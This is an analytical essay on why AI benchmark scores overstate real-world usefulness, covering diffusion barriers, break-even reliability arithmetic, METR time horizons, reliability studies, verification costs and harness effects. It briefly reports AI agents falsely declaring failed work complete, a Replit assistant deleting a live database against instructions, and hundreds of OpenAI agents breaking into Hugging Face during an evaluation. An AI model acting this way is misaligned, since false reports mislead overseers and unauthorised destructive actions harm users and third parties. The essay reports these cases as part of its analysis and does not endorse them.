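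In September 2025 the two authors published a guide to their essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish deployment from diffusion, because millions of people can have access to a feature without using it. They report that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI added a switch to ChatGPT that chose the model automatically. This is good evidence for an adoption barrier, since the thinking models were already available and most people hadn't selected them.

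Doctors are another of the guide's examples. Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but that includes using it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

In the guide, the authors also change their minds about the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast. They had dismissed it as a cognitive bias, but now think it has a real cause. People who went online in the 1990s had to wait for computers to become affordable, and many practised at work or at a friend's house in the meantime. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. The authors think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people usually decide not to, for reasons that "might be rational or irrational". As with the non-users in Bick and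 colleagues' survey, those reasons could reflect either a lack of ability in the AI or a lag in adoption.

### Learning to drive by driving

Kapoor and Narayanan say that innovation and diffusion form a feedback loop, rather than a sequence in which ability comes first and use follows. Their main example is the self-driving car. As the technology improved, developers could let cars drive in more realistic conditions. That gave them better data, which they used to improve the technology further.

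"AI as Normal Technology" compares this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero went through the same kind of loop in a few hours, because losing a practice game harms no one. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could expand driving in each round only as far as was safe.

An invented example shows how much limited permission can slow improvement. Suppose a car has a fault that shows up once in every million miles. A test fleet that is allowed to drive only 10,000 miles a month will encounter it about once every eight years on average, while a fleet that drives a million miles a month will encounter it about once a month. Even if the cars are identical and the engineers equally good, the second company will fix the fault years earlier.

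Some faults also appear only in ordinary use. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, mentions Waymo's driverless cars, which crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another incessantly. It also points out that in 2025, after about twenty years of development, Waymo's service still did not cover freeways or snow. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in parts of California and Arizona that November, roughly five years after it began offering driverless rides to the public in Phoenix.

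The loop can also run in reverse. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, Waymo's main rival, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Without the permits, Cruise could not gain driverless experience there, and in December 2024 its owner, General Motors, said it would stop funding the service.

This record fits the loop, but it would look much the same if driving were simply a hard technical problem that took twenty years to solve. A better test would compare places that allowed the same cars at different times, to see whether the cars became reliable sooner where they were allowed earlier.

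AI is easier to introduce in most office work than in driving, because someone can check a draft before it does any harm. Kapoor and Narayanan still expect slow feedback loops there. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so developers may have to learn each industry separately, and sometimes each firm. Firms may also refuse to share their data, which would prevent an AI company from learning in many places at once.

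### Can better models remove the barriers?

The account separates ability from use at any given moment. If every city admitted today's Waymo cars tomorrow, the extra driving they did would measure the effect of permission alone. Over ten years, the comparison no longer isolates permission, because if cities had admitted the cars earlier, the cars would also be better now. The two explanations remain distinct in concept, but they are not independent causes, since part of what the cars can't do today is a result of past restrictions.

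The capability–reliability gap, in which a system can do a task but not consistently, is part of both explanations. Narayanan lists it both as a reason why tests of models don't show whether products are useful and as a limit on the speed of adoption. That is reasonable, because a score that ignores reliability overstates how useful the system is, and poor reliability also delays adoption. But anyone who adds the effect of measurement error to the effect of slow adoption would count the same unreliability twice.

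The AI as Normal Technology guide separates the two explanations more sharply. Its economic case, in summary, is that "diffusion barriers won't be overcome through capability improvement". For some barriers this is convincing. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks, and a better language model will not by itself reform the institutions responsible. The guide adds that earlier technology has often already sped up the parts of a job that AI handles well, while regulation or other outside constraints keep the real bottlenecks in place.

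The claim that better AI can't speed up adoption is much weaker when safety is the obstacle. If a hospital avoids a tool because it misses too many cases, a tool that misses fewer will be easier to adopt. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that this is an improvement in reliability, which they distinguish from capability. That would save the claim but make it much less interesting, because it would then mean only that better scores can't speed up adoption while reliability stays the same. Patel and Amodei could both accept that narrower claim.

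Their more substantial reply, based on the feedback loop, is that laboratories can't supply the reliability in advance because it comes from use. This is probably truer of some tasks than others. A computer can run a program and check the result millions of times without a customer, but nobody can test a change in hospital routine that way.

Unwritten knowledge is an even harder case for Kapoor and Narayanan. They count it as a barrier to diffusion, but acquiring it requires learning on the job, which Patel thinks the models can't do. If a laboratory built a model that picked up a firm's habits as a new employee does, the improved capability would remove a diffusion barrier. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that one breakthrough will make AI learn from few examples in every setting, and they may be right, but this forecast about research doesn't show that the barrier lies outside the technology.

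Amodei's remark that large companies cut short their usual purchasing procedures for Claude Code also counts against the claim, if he is right. The guide is less categorical elsewhere. The team behind it runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, and wants it to give warning when agents pass the capability thresholds for large effects in a given field. The guide calls those thresholds "necessary but not always sufficient", which implies that passing one is sometimes enough. It also acknowledges that reaching them would put its views about non-technical barriers under much more strain. If agents passed the threshold in a field and nothing changed there for years, the lag explanation would have strong support.

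### Replies from the other side

*AI 2027*, also published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, replied to Kapoor and Narayanan in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He disputes six of their theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists and that AI progress has strict speed limits. According to the AI as Normal Technology guide, much of his view depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If that happened quickly, we could learn little about later products from decades of experience with today's.

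The guide answers that better technical design can't overcome bottlenecks outside the system. The authors add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives. This is a fair admission, but it is hard to reconcile with their answer. If external bottlenecks held however good the design became, self-improvement would give the authors no special reason to doubt their thesis.

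Second Thoughts suggests two further replies that defenders of fast progress might make. The first is that earlier technologies forced firms to reorganise, but AI may be flexible enough to fit existing jobs, so the adoption lag would shrink as AI becomes more capable. The second is that AI may be so useful that bold firms adopt it despite the obstacles and drive out the cautious ones, as Uber did by disregarding taxi laws. Most firms would still be slow to adopt AI, but that wouldn't matter for long.

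Kapoor and Narayanan partly answer the second by predicting that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to make business sense, so a reckless firm may not beat its competitors. In the guide, they also say that in highly competitive fields, such as legal services, productivity gains can set off an arms race that adds little value for society. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write more and longer filings, each may have to keep up with the other while the court resolves no more disputes. This gap in usefulness would exist even if tests were accurate and everyone used AI.

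Second Thoughts concludes that the account depends mostly on a prediction that no fast path leads to AI general enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and on a choice to keep humans in charge and not abandon safety measures for speed. So Kapoor and Narayanan want some of the delay they describe. An economist who measured all of it as lost value would be counting the delay from sensible precautions as a failure to adopt.

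### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. In November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with eleven points of agreement. Several concern safety and government policy, such as audits of AI companies and keeping AI away from critical systems.

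Both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans. Until then, industries will hand over tasks gradually, as they become convinced that AI is reliable enough and build the infrastructure and new workflows it needs. So both camps accept that adoption depends partly on what the systems can do and partly on what firms build around them.

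They also expected AI to saturate most existing benchmarks soon. They thought AI systems might outscore the best humans by 2027 or 2028 even on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve. Yet none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient flight, but she won't book you to London by accident and then tell you that she booked Paris. *AI 2027* holds that such flaws will probably disappear within ten years, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect them to last much longer.

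Both camps accept that benchmark scores overstate real-world usefulness, but they disagree about how much. Kapoor and Narayanan think a system could solve the software problems in SWE-bench better than any human and still be unable to replace software engineers. *AI 2027* treats some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Saturated benchmarks therefore can't settle the disagreement.

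Kapoor and Narayanan disagree more deeply with *AI 2027* about where ability comes from. According to Asterisk, they regard any AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, and think that building it will require a feedback loop with the real world. On that view, it makes little sense to ask how able a general system is before anyone has put it to work. *AI 2027* holds that a laboratory could produce AGI first and the world could adjust afterwards. Both sides agree that if strong AGI appeared and came into use within a decade, things would not be normal. This is a large concession from Kapoor and Narayanan, because it means that a big enough improvement in capability would overcome the barriers, though they don't expect one so soon.

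### Additions in 2026

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their economic argument in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agrees with them about jobs, noting that American growth has been average, that unemployment is below 5%, and that employment and wages are rising even in some occupations that had seemed vulnerable to AI. These figures fit their account, but they would also fit if the models were much worse than their scores suggest. Economic indicators measure only the last of the four stages, so they can't show which stage is slowing AI down.

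According to the same reply, attackers can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Criminals don't need compliance approval to use a capable model, so harmful uses may show what the models can do sooner than useful ones.

A day later, they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google did not say how many attempts it had taken to write, what counted as human help, or whether the agents had copied existing code. The group favours tests like this, which it calls open-world evaluations, because a benchmark can't practically cover such long tasks. A realistic task avoids one problem of construct validity, but the result can still overstate what the agents did if people put a lot of unreported work into the prompt.

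They nevertheless think Google's experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. Six months earlier, they had signed a statement that AI would not be able to do this before strong AGI.

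## Whether adoption waits for reliability

Unreliability is part of both explanations of the usefulness gap, and a short calculation shows why it is hard to assign to only one.

### A break-even rule

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to give a certain kind of task to an AI system. A correct result saves the firm an amount V compared with doing the task itself, and an error costs it L. Integration, which covers software, training, legal review and the like, costs k per task. If the system gets a proportion r of the tasks right, the firm gains on average

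rV − (1 − r)L − k

per task. Using the system pays if this is at least zero, which means that r must be at least

r* = (L + k) / (V + L)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a correct result saves a firm $100 and an error costs it $400. To break even, the firm needs a system that is right 84% of the time if integration costs $20 a task, and 92% of the time if it costs $60.

If a system is right 88% of the time, the firm with the $20 cost gains $20 a task by using it, and the firm with the $60 cost loses $20. Managers at the second firm can truthfully say either that the system is too unreliable or that it costs too much to adopt, because they would break even if it were right 92% of the time or if integration cost $40. Both complaints are about the same comparison, so researchers may learn little from a survey that offers them as separate reasons for not using AI.

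The two explanations are separable at the extremes. With these stakes, a system that is right less than 80% of the time loses money even if integration is free, and even a perfect system loses money if integration costs more than $100 a task. Between those limits, better reliability and cheaper integration can substitute for each other.

Integration also costs less per task when a firm has more tasks to automate. A $60,000 project costs $60 per task over 1,000 tasks and $20 over 3,000. A large firm can therefore accept a less reliable system than a small firm can, which may partly explain why large firms use AI more.

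Under this rule, if a system improves from 70% to 80%, the firm with the $20 cost still has no use for it, but a further improvement to 85% makes it worth using for every task of this kind. Test scores can therefore rise for years without making the system useful to that firm, even if the tests are accurate and the firm would adopt the system as soon as it was worth buying.

### Errors over many steps

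Reliability is much harder to achieve on long tasks. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a 20-step task without error about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A system that gets each step right 99% of the time does so about 82% of the time. The two systems would score only four points apart on a test of single steps, but the second would complete more than twice as many 20-step tasks.

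Neither reaches 84%. A system has to get 99.1% of steps right to reach 84%, and 99.6% to reach 92%. Raising the integration cost from $20 to $60 therefore roughly halves the error rate the firm can tolerate at each step, from 0.9% to 0.4%.

This arithmetic assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that the system never recovers from a mistake. Real agents often notice and fix their errors, but they can also misread something at step two and base ten later steps on it.

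Researchers have looked for evidence on this in data from METR, a research organisation that compares AI agents with skilled people on software tasks. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute a person would need for the task, so every agent would have a half-life. In 2026 he withdrew the proposal and concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's success curves can't support that conclusion either.

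Suppose an agent has a 1% risk of failing at each step on half of its tasks and a 20% risk on the other half. About 64% of its attempts get through the first five steps. Of the attempts that complete 15 steps, 93% get through the next five. The risk per step is constant on every task, but it appears to fall because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks by then.

Zhao learns more by comparing repeated runs of the same task. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results are evidence against a risk of failure that stays constant or falls during a task. Either the risk rises, or the time a person needs is a poor guide to how hard the task is for AI. The analysis relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and the result in METR's newer data depends on how METR obtained the human times. If the risk rises, a system that is 99% reliable on each of its early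 steps will complete fewer than 82% of 20-step tasks.

### The same model at 50% and 80%

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At an 80% success rate, its horizon was 27 minutes.

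Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If the ratio between its 80% and 50% horizons is the same as its predecessor's, its 80% horizon is a little over an hour. This estimate is rough because METR changed its set of tasks between the two models. METR (2026) found that other reasonable ways of fitting the data mostly lower recent 50% horizons and often raise the 80% ones, so the true difference between the two horizons may be smaller. The difference persists in newer models, though. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours in May 2026, and Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, notes that performance on the 80% version was much lower.

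METR fits an S-shaped curve to its results, and the two figures for Opus 4.5 are enough to reconstruct it. The firm with the $20 integration cost needs 84% reliability, which the curve predicts for tasks of about 17 minutes. The firm with the $60 cost needs 92%, which it predicts for tasks of between four and five minutes. These estimates extrapolate from a noisy curve and assume that longer tasks have the same stakes as short ones. Still, two firms could read the same five-hour headline and find the model useful only for tasks of minutes, with the limit nearly four times as long for one firm as for the other.

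These tests also mostly leave out the harm an error can do beyond the failed task. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of its tasks are "punishing". An agent that breaks something at a bank, for example, may ruin other people's work too.

Results from inside AI companies suggest that the difference matters in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared projections from METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own research work. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than projected. Slow adoption is an unlikely cause at a company that builds the models. But staff may have assigned harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

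METR has also tried to measure a break-even point directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. METR estimated that AI was cheaper only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. The test covers one highly optimised task and the human cost is uncertain, but the result is closer to what a buyer needs to know than a success rate.

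### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, first released in February 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four dimensions, and measures them in twelve ways.

| Dimension | Question | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | Agents often fail tasks they have already solved |
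| Robustness | Does it cope with faults and changed wording? | Most handle technical faults well, but rewording an instruction can throw them off |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Recent models judge their average success better, but often can't tell which tasks they will fail |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Violations have fallen, and wrong charges and refunds are the most common |

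The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each attempted 165 general-assistant questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random.

Current results on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* range from 16.7% to 80.0% for accuracy, but only from 0.69 to 0.87 for overall reliability. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability produced small gains in reliability.

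The tracker also corrects an error in the February version, which gave an outcome consistency of zero to any task with mixed results. *New Paper*, a summary by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan from that time, therefore reported consistency of 30% to 75%. The correct score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. The corrected scores range from 55% to 87%.

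An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent by this measure. The least accurate agent on the tracker, at 16.7%, scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than most of the others. So consistency is not the r in the break-even rule, which is closer to accuracy. It affects adoption by helping a firm learn which tasks to give an agent. Suppose two agents each get 60% of a firm's tasks right. One always succeeds on the same 60%, and the other has a 60% chance on every task. With the stakes above and a $20 integration cost, the second agent loses the firm an average of $120 a task. The first loses just as much if the firm uses it for everything, but once the firm has learned which tasks the agent can do, the firm gains $80 on each of those.

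Rabanser and colleagues think unsupervised high-stakes work needs accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stop mattering. Under the break-even rule, a 99.9% requirement implies that an error loses about 800 times what a correct result saves. That ratio is plausible for a power station but far too high for most office work.

The evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy is also weaker than the headline suggests. In Princeton's results for τ-bench (airline, clean), accuracy rose from 60.3% with GPT-5.2 to 79.5% with GPT-5.5, and reliability rose from 0.81 to 0.89. The gap to a perfect score shrank by 48% for accuracy and by a similar 42% for reliability. On GAIA, though, GPT-5.5 was no more reliable than its predecessor.

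*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business workflow tasks, with twenty attempts at each. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46% of single attempts, but its estimated chance of completing a task twenty times in a row was only 12%. The newer GPT-6 Astra did better, at 58% and 47%. Reliability improved much faster than accuracy between these two models, since single-attempt accuracy rose by about a quarter while the chance of twenty successes roughly quadrupled. Kimi-K3, another new model, was less consistent. It solved 94% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of twenty successes in a row was 18%.

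Which model is better may also depend on how the buyer will use it. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents five attempts at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 36. But Astra earned full credit on all five attempts for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5. A firm that can easily recognise a correct answer would therefore prefer Opus 5.5, while one that has to accept the first answer would prefer Astra.

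Some failures that look like unreliability are due to a lack of ability. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared ordinary tasks with versions that had added hazards. The five strongest models fell from 92.9% on the ordinary tasks to 46.3% on the versions with hazards. For every model that was run four times, more of the lost tasks were ones it could no longer solve at all than ones it solved only sometimes. A buyer who saw only the drop might plan to run the agent several times and keep the best result, but that would recover less than half of the loss.

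### What checking costs

A firm can use a less reliable system if somebody checks its work. In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls this extra work a "verification tax". A spreadsheet may contain bad inputs, but its arithmetic is reliable. AI can make plausible errors, so whoever is responsible for the result has to reconstruct the reasoning and test the claims. The checker needs the same expertise that AI was supposed to replace, and checking may take all the time that AI saved.

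The break-even rule can include the cost of checking. Suppose a check costs c per task and catches every error, so the firm discards the bad drafts and does those tasks itself. The error cost L then drops out, and the required reliability becomes (c + k)/V. With the earlier figures and a $20 integration cost, a $30 check lowers the requirement from 84% to 50%, but a $60 check lowers it only to 80%. If the check costs more than $80, even a system that makes no errors won't break even.

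The benefit of AI depends on how easily someone can recognise a correct result. Frey points out that in customer support, where AI has raised productivity, tasks are standard and answers are easy to judge. By contrast, in a randomised trial, experienced open-source programmers working on their own projects took about 19% longer with AI, mostly because of prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The trial shows that checking can take up all the time AI saves, but it took place in early 2025 with much weaker models, so this may no longer be the case.

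Agents also do little to help their users find failures. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of ten models in Claude Code in which three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. Other AI systems can do some of the checking. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), Mollick used AI critics, fact-checkers and judges on his projects with a recent Claude model. They found errors and proposed fixes, but he had to judge for himself whether the work as a whole was too long, repetitive or dull.

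People have to check AI's work because it makes plausible mistakes. If it made fewer of them, firms could check only a sample. The verification tax is therefore a result of unreliability, though it looks like an obstacle to adoption because it appears in the firm's accounts as staff time. This counts against Frey's claim that productivity will disappoint "not because the technology is weak".

### Using unreliable tools anyway

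People sometimes adopt AI before it is reliable. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability, because a programmer reviews each suggestion before it takes effect. In brainstorming, a bad idea does almost no harm. If L is zero and integration costs $20, the break-even rule requires only 20% reliability.

Others adopt AI before it is reliable, even when the stakes are high. Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in a Manhattan bankruptcy court that contained citations fabricated by AI. Frey reports that the opposing lawyers, rather than the firm's own review, caught the errors. Rabanser and colleagues recall that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

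The break-even rule assumes that one decision-maker knows r and bears all the consequences. In practice, an employee who uses AI benefits from the time saved, while her employer and its clients bear most of the harm from an error. She may also think the tool is more reliable than it is. Adoption therefore depends on how reliable users think the tool is and how much of the harm from errors falls on them.

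Payment can influence adoption more than reliability does. In the early 2000s Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying extra for the use of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, which led clinics to use it for most screening. In 2015 the radiologist Constance Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with and without the software, and found that it had not made radiologists more accurate.

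### Hybrid corn

The classic study of profit and adoption is about hybrid corn. Hybrid seed, made by crossing inbred lines, gave American farmers yields perhaps 15–20% higher than ordinary seed. In the late 1930s, Iowa farmers went from planting it on 10% of their corn land to 90% in about four years. Alabama farmers started later and took longer.

In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches fitted an S-shaped curve to each area's adoption figures, giving each a starting date, a speed and a ceiling. He found that farmers adopted hybrids faster, and eventually planted more of their land with them, where the extra profit per acre was larger. On this account, Alabama's farmers lagged because they had less to gain, not because they were especially backward.

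The date when adoption began in each region depended on the seed companies. No hybrid grew well everywhere, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region, and they went first to the regions where they could sell most. For years Alabama's farmers had no suitable hybrid, although hybrids had done very well in Iowa. An observer who judged hybrid corn by its Iowa yields would have mistaken Alabama's lack of suitable seed for slow adoption.

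Profit does not fully explain how quickly farmers adopted hybrid corn. The sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed Iowa farmers for a 1943 study and found that most had heard of hybrids years before planting any, and that many began with a small part of their land. The farmers delayed even though hybrids suited Iowa and the gain there was large, but they spent part of that time finding out how well the seed did on their own soil. A firm that tries AI on a few tasks first is likewise finding out how well it works for that firm.

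### Radiology

Radiology looks like the opposite case, with excellent test results but little sign of the expected fall in demand for radiologists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. A year later, Stanford researchers reported that their system CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than practising radiologists. Yet Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that in 2025 American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places, and radiologists' average pay was 48% higher than in 2015.

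Narayanan observed in 2025 that radiologists had embraced AI while their numbers grew, so a failure to adopt it does not explain why the profession persists. He also knew of no defined task at which radiologists still outperformed AI. He suspects that the hardest part of a job lies at the boundaries between tasks, which a list of tasks leaves out. If he is right, the profession will persist even if the tests are accurate and the tools are widely used.

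His premise about the tasks may be too favorable to AI. In 2018 the physician John Zech and colleagues tested a pneumonia detector on X-rays from hospitals other than those where it had trained. In three of five comparisons, it did worse than it had on X-rays from its training hospitals. Neural networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from, so the detector could use the hospital as a clue to how common pneumonia was there. A system like this can outperform a radiologist on the test but do worse than her at a hospital in another city, in which case its test score overstates its ability.

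Law and insurance also affect adoption. Regulators cleared most of these tools to assist a doctor, not to replace one. Mousa found that some malpractice policies cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. Under such a policy, a hospital that removed the radiologist would have to pay for a missed cancer itself, which greatly raises L and pushes the required reliability close to 100%. The insurers are holding back a useful technology if the tools perform as well at that hospital as they did in the tests, but otherwise they have judged the risk correctly.

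### Competence and coordination

In November 2026, EconoTimes reported that AI's economic effects may depend on when it crosses two capability thresholds. The report draws on *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper whose theoretical model separates an agent's skill at particular tasks (competence) from how well it works with others (coordination). The researchers stress that the results are scenarios, not forecasts.

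In the main example, coders have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding skill and average writing skill, which stays low if either is low. A coder working alone therefore has a competence of only 1.8, while a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI with a skill of 3 at both would have a competence of 3, so it would beat each person in an individual test but lose to the mixed firm.

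Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully grow. More people can divide the work more finely, but they also lose time and information in passing it to one another. In the example, output per worker is highest when the number of workers is

1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1

The specialists have a coordination level of 0.75, so their best firm size is six people. At 0.95 the best size is 34, and at 0.99 it is 174. At 1 or above, the best size has no limit, because every additional worker makes the others more productive.

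If AI becomes more competent than any human but coordinates no better, each copy produces more. Prices and wages change, but the best AI firm still has only about seven copies. If coordination passes 1, a single AI firm can take over a large market, even if its skills at the tasks are modest. Some human specialists keep their jobs in a smaller market, where a giant firm could not sell enough to benefit from its size.

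EconoTimes associates abrupt change with crossing the coordination threshold. But in one of the paper's examples, all twelve human specialists lose their jobs when AI coordination reaches about 0.85, well short of 1, because AI-only firms then become cheaper than human-only ones. The jump depends on relative costs, as in the break-even rule, and doesn't require unlimited growth.

In the model, adoption has no lag because firms reorganise and prices adjust at once, and the AI's abilities are known. Even so, AI can outscore the average person and change little, because the tests measure agents working alone while firms sell the work of teams. Imas and colleagues think this helps explain the present usefulness gap, and that today's models still coordinate poorly. They cite a 2025 study in which multi-agent systems failed on 41–87% of tasks, and an OpenAI researcher who said in September 2026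 that agents trained to work together easily fall back on working separately.

They also cite the July 2026 incident in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents together broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. They treat it as a breakdown, because the agents shared false beliefs and abandoned their assigned tasks. But it is also evidence that hundreds of agents can organise themselves, so coordination may be less of an obstacle than the older failure rates suggest. In their model, coordination is a fixed trait of each agent. It also depends on the software and procedures that agents use to pass work to one another, which a firm can change without waiting for better AI.

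## Whether investment around a model raises what it can do

The break-even rule treated reliability, r, as given. But a firm that has bought a model can still change how often the model succeeds, for instance by giving it better information or teaching staff how to use it. A model's effective capability, f(m, x), is how well model m does a given kind of work, where x is everything around the model. This includes the harness, which is the software that supplies a model with tools, memory, instructions and retries, as well as the firm's data, its staff's skills and the way they divide the work. Spending on any of these is complementary investment.

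A model's performance depends on the conditions it works under, and a firm's conditions can differ from a benchmark's. Suppose a model correctly handles 80% of a set of insurance claims when testers give it every relevant document in one folder. At an insurer whose documents are spread across three databases and several people's inboxes, the same model correctly handles 55% of the same claims. A critic of benchmarks can say that the test was unrepresentative, because insurers don't keep their documents in one folder. Someone who blames slow adoption can say that the insurer hasn't yet invested in putting its documents in one place. They are explaining the same 25-point gap, and they may agree about every measurement.

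Real gaps also arise because tests and jobs involve different tasks. The argument covers only the part of a gap that changing x could close, so its importance depends on how much x matters.

### The same model with two harnesses

Investment around a model can matter a great deal on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Players have to work out each game's rules and aim by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions they need compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score in September 2026 was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Those scores come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before acting, but the full results allow a comparison at the same setting.

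| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The second harness added 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Its best run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the second harness than with maximum effort in the first.

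The harnesses differ in what they carry forward. The standard harness keeps only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next, and when the conversation grows too long, it condenses the earlier part (OpenAI calls this compaction).

OpenAI had already found how much this matters with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while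 producing about a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize nevertheless treats the standard harness as the fair way to compare models from different companies, because every model gets the same minimal setup. If each company used its own harness, a higher score might only mean that one company's engineers had built better memory software. The standard harness also provides all the information a player needs to solve the games, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve them with only that.

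OpenAI objects that the same conditions can suit one model better than another. It trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it tests them in a situation they were not built for. Both sides have a point, since a researcher comparing companies' models needs the same conditions for all of them, while a customer who wants to know what Astra will do for her needs conditions like her own.

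Comparing scores from different harnesses can overstate how much a model has improved. TNW admits that it was among the many outlets that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. That comparison changes both the model (m) and the investment around it (x). With the standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement.

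The harness comparison doesn't explain why firms get less from AI than tests lead them to expect, because here the test understated what the model could do. OpenAI says it uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, so ordinary customers already had a better harness than the official benchmark used. The customers most likely to have the worse harness are developers who build their own software on OpenAI's older API, which it advises them to stop using. The test also used puzzle games with fixed rules, which are very different from office work.

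### Showing start-ups where to use AI

Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, changed x but not m in a field experiment with 515 high-growth start-ups. Every firm received access to frontier models, usage credits and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, a summary by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of how other companies had reorganised their production, teams and business models around AI, while the remaining firms attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

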